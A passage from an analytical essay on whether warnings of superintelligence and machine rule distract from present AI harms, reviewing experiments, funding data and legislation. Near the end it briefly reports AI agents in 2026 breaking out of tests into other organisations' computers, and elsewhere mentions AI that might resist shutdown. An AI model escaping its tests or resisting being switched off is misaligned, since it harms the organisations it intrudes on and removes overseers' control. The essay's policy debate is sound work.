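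In December 2025, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, extended the argument to research funding and law in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He writes that philanthropists have paid for a great deal of AI safety research and that "money shapes what researchers study". In law, he thinks, "the political energy clusters around future, speculative systems". He also accuses executives of presenting AI as inevitable for their own benefit, and he takes their claim that nobody can stop progress to mean that the public can't stop them.

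Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who helped start the copyright lawsuits against makers of generative AI, makes the more practical complaint that science-fiction scenarios are "primarily a vessel for fear" and do not point to realistic changes in policy (*Big AI to humanity*, 2026). Yet he takes machine rule seriously. In *Domination* (2024), he proposed defining artificial general intelligence as "any synthetic intelligence that can dominate humans" and wrote that he feared becoming a domesticated animal in its pasture. He expects such a machine to be stupid rather than brilliant, and to keep people quiet by giving them things they like. He rejects the "Skynet fallacy", named after the machine in the *Terminator* films, of expecting the danger to take whatever form makes the best cinema.

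In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to calling AI "superhuman" because the word encourages "the growing devaluation of human agency and autonomy". Her objection doesn't exactly fit any of the four claims. In her view, a machine that solves problems faster but has no feelings, empathy or moral intelligence is not more than human. She agrees with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that unreliable AI is dangerous in infrastructure and defence. If she is right about the word, warnings of machine rule might help to bring it about, since people who think machines are superior may defer to them more readily. That would need testing, and AI enthusiasts use the word too.

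These critics cite many harms. O'Sullivan mentions handheld devices that direct and time workers in Amazon warehouses, moderators who spend their days looking at images of child abuse, and air pollution from Elon Musk's AI company in a largely Black part of Memphis. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* adds the water that data centres use for cooling, which it puts at 360,000 gallons a day for a medium-sized centre.

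One of the best-documented cases comes from American health care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that helped to choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of illness. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software underestimated how sick the Black patients were. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Working with the manufacturer, they then reduced the bias by 84%, mainly by having the software predict illness as well as cost. It would be a serious matter if talk of superintelligence had delayed such a simple fix.

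### What frightening headlines do to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about attention in three online experiments, which they report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

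Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings.

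| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (may be chance) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (may be chance) | +0.07 (may be chance) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (may be chance) |

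Most of these results contradict the objection. The headlines made participants more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more likely to believe that AI could cause immediate harm. Participants thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is the exception. The objection predicts such a fall, and after correction for the many hypotheses the researchers tested, it narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (P = 0.051). It did not recur in Study 3, which was larger. Judging by its P value, the Study 3 estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so it is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in Study 2. But the studies differed in design, since participants in Study 3 rated every statement and those in Study 2 rated only one of each kind. Hoes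 and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a slightly weaker claim than the title of their article.

The experiments leave much of the objection unanswered. Participants can give every harm the highest rating, but newspapers have limited space on their front pages. Participants saw only five headlines, far fewer than people see over years of coverage, and those headlines were about catastrophe rather than benevolent rule by machines. Members of the public also do not set research budgets or draft bills. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this last point, saying that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

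### Money and researchers

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. This shows that safety research is well funded, but the paper gives no comparable figure for research on present harms and doesn't show that other research lost money. Whether it did depends largely on what the donors would otherwise have funded. A foundation whose main aim is to prevent human extinction might have spent the money on preventing pandemics instead, in which case research on biased software lost nothing. But a university that can appoint only one professor of AI does have to choose between safety research and research on present harms.

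Counts of published papers give some idea of where researchers went. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety rose from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics, the field that studies discrimination, privacy and similar harms. Ethics still kept a share of roughly 5% to 7%. Its yearly output rose almost fourfold, from 318 papers to 1,213, while the conferences as a whole grew about threefold. Paper counts cannot show whether ethics would have grown even faster without competition from safety.

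Silva and Oduro are more worried about what safety researchers leave out. Direct harm to society comes up in 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers, and just 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. The contrast is partly due to the method, which put each paper in a single category, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would count as ethics. Even so, a government that took advice only from safety researchers would hear from few people who had studied anything like the health-care software.

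The two fields look more evenly matched in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 were on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 on a mixture of the two. It also found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, although about half of the researchers with two or more papers had published in both. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds much more about labour conditions and the environment in ethics research, while work on interpreting the inner mechanisms of AI models is almost confined to safety.

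A paper on AI safety may have little to do with machine rule. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) surveyed the field, found a wide range of motives, and argues that this contradicts the popular picture of safety research as mainly about existential risk. To show that the machine-rule scenario has taken money from nearer problems, one would therefore have to count only the safety funding spent on that scenario.

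### What legislators did

O'Sullivan supports his claim about law with examples from three places. The American example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its firmest duties on developers of very large models. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, almost eleven months before the essay appeared. The revocation removed the provisions on discrimination as well as those on powerful models, so opponents of regulation set back people worried about either kind of harm, and neither group gained at the other's expense.

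The European Union's AI Act fits the objection somewhat better. Since August 2025, it has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that could pose systemic risks. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for software used in hiring, credit and policing until December 2027 because technical standards were late. In the meantime, the rules on powerful models don't help a job applicant rejected by biased software.

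Britain provides the closest thing to a documented case of this distraction. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government thereby dropped the kind of harm that the health-care software caused. But it was not simply putting future harms ahead of present ones, because the institute also set up a team on criminal misuse, whose concerns include AI-generated images of child abuse.

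Companies' own rules are similarly selective. Silva and Oduro observe that the safety frameworks of leading developers mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most set no threshold at which the company must act on racial discrimination by a model, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discrimination.

California has passed laws on both catastrophic AI risks and nearer harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. In autumn 2025 he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risks and, two weeks later, a law on companion chatbots. At least in a state with a large legislature and staff, work on one kind of harm does not seem to have prevented work on the other.

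### Do warnings of doom help to sell AI?

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction objection as a formal argument. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. If such talk has these effects, the argument goes, it distracts from real harms. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter that Gebru and Bender attacked.

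Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives are prominent in debates on AI policy, though academics, politicians and campaigners take part too. Tobacco and energy executives gained great influence while playing down the dangers of their products, so executives can gain influence without frightening people. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the objection is largely unsupported, but they allow that some distraction could occur, because work on nearer harms, such as removing biased material from training data, may do little to prevent a takeover.

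Their reconstruction makes the objection easier to defeat than it should be. They list all four effects in one premise, when a critic needs only one serious effect. They also ask whether talk of existential risk caused the companies' power. O'Sullivan could agree that it did not and still say that the companies use such talk to protect the power they have.

The companies' behaviour in November 2026 is better evidence. If the prospect of machine rule were good for business, executives would have had little reason to compete to disown it, as Altman, Wang and Amodei did, or to worry privately that it was feeding a public backlash. But a week before the dispute, investors had paid record sums for shares in Anthropic, whose chief executive has warned about AI for years. Warnings may both impress investors and alarm voters, so executives have reason to tailor their words to each audience.

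Lurid scenarios can also help companies by making every critic look foolish. Butterick's 2024 essay opens with an American congressman who, while defending light regulation, granted that AI might have very bad effects but said these did not include an army of evil robots. Remarks like this could reduce support for someone who wants rules on hiring software and has never mentioned robots.

### Comparing unlike risks

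In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) think ordinary risk management could make this debate more productive. They suggest placing each risk on a chart by likelihood and impact. They tentatively rate runaway AI as unlikely but enormously harmful, and bias as extremely likely but less harmful overall. People can then decide whether to tolerate each risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A well-run chemical company similarly deals with this year's spills while preparing for changes that threaten its whole business.

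The chart would help people who disagree about probabilities, but it is less useful to those who think the warnings themselves have political effects. Sætra and Danaher ask both sides to consider those effects separately from the size of the risk, though they admit that some critics will refuse. Emily Bender, for instance, has said that people who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms.

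There is also a mathematical reason for refusing. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations, and almost no present harm is that large. Loi and colleagues object that such figures rest on guesses and ignore dignity and rights. Some people do reason this way. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Yet even someone who accepts the arithmetic should ask how much the next million dollars would achieve. Correcting the health-care software was cheap and certain to help, while nobody knows how much a given grant reduces the risk of extinction.

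Tegmark's reasoning does not carry over to machine domination. People under a machine government would still need medical care and fair treatment, and the machine would decide whether they got them. The case against machine rule also does not depend on multiplying small probabilities by huge numbers. Sparrow objects to machine rule because of its effect on people's freedom, and by his standard an unaccountable benefits office is wrong for the same reason as an AI government that nobody can remove. Anyone who opposes machine rule on those grounds should not neglect the benefits office.

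### Small disasters that add up

Present harms might also be part of the larger danger. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In the decisive kind, a superintelligence causes the catastrophe abruptly. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until some shock brings it down. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, compares the accumulative kind to climate change, in which each emission seems trivial.

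In her example, set in 2040, AI-generated fakes have made public discussion almost impossible, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets collapse, people who no longer believe any news begin to riot, governments cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

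One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh argues that today's world is much more connected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. Others may object that so many interacting causes are too complicated to predict. She replies that this is a reason to monitor them, with separate bodies watching each sector and sharing their findings, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

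The pandemic is an awkward example for her, because most economies recovered from it within a few years. Her story shows how a collapse might start, but not why people could never rebuild. It also ends in chaos with nobody in charge, rather than in machine domination, though the two could share causes. A country that had lost its trusted newspapers and experienced officials would be less able to survive a blackout or take power back from machines.

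If Kasirzadeh is right, much of the supposed competition for resources disappears, because a regulator who reduces surveillance or fraud also reduces existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already suggested that existing AI could make other disasters, such as nuclear war, more likely. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against drawing a sharp line between catastrophic harms and others in the field. But Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every harm accumulates. The health-care software could have failed Black patients for decades without endangering civilisation, and somebody who cared about present harms only as steps towards collapse would have had no reason to fix it.

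Fixing present harms may not be enough to prevent a takeover either. An auditor who checked hiring software for bias, for example, would learn nothing about whether it might resist being switched off. Swoboda and colleagues argue that people may have to study extreme scenarios to learn which human failings matter most. They are responding to the argument that AI is dangerous only in combination with failings such as carelessness and greed, so people can work on those failings and largely ignore superintelligence.

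### The reverse charge

People who fear machine rule can make the reverse accusation that attention to present harms crowds out the larger danger. Price comes close to this in his reply to *Nature*. His rule is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while a survey of its engineers suggested a rate nearer 1 in 100. Price argues that since many leading AI researchers are worried, an editor who tells them to stop talking needs to be extraordinarily sure they are wrong.

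This is a good reply to anyone who wants the subject dropped, but it does not settle how much money or attention the danger should get. Price himself wants people to work on both kinds of risk, as do Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article in *TIME*. The Pro-Human AI Declaration also includes both kinds in one list.

There is some evidence for the reverse charge, that nearer harms distract from catastrophic risks. When Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks in 2024, he complained that it ignored smaller, specialised models, which might prove just as harmful. He was also worried about burdening California's AI companies, so his concern for other risks may not have been decisive. The charge looks weak among researchers, since safety papers grew from a tiny share to a larger share than ethics papers in five years.

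### What 2026 changed

In 2023 Gebru and colleagues described "powerful digital minds" as imaginary. That is harder to defend after a year in which AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' computers. Butterick, who is sceptical of science-fiction scenarios, accepts that systems are already hacking their way out, though he still doubts that one will design a supervirus. Even Émile Torres, who with Gebru has traced the movement behind AI safety to eugenics, now says that companies are deploying "extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people". *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) blames the companies, as critics of AI's owners generally do, but Torres no longer seems to consider their products harmless.

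The break-ins are also hard to classify as near or distant harms. The organisations whose systems the agents entered were victims in the ordinary sense, and a court could consider who should compensate them. But the same incidents are evidence about takeover, so an investigation would be useful to people on both sides of the argument.

Butterick doubts that anyone will act on such an investigation. He points out that the United States already has laws against malicious software, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that federal authorities will not use them against AI companies. He thinks more laws would be an empty gesture while that continues. Accident investigators would also achieve little without a regulator to impose rules, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for airlines. If he is right, the main obstacle to dealing with present harms is the government's unwillingness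 to enforce the law, which would remain even if everyone stopped talking about machine rule.

Events in 2026 also gave the critics some support. In late November, newspapers were reporting an argument among executives about whether machines should one day govern, while the Pentagon had still not published its findings on the school in Minab. The argument probably did not cause the delay, since members of Congress had been demanding the findings since July, months before the argument began, and the Pentagon was already withholding them.
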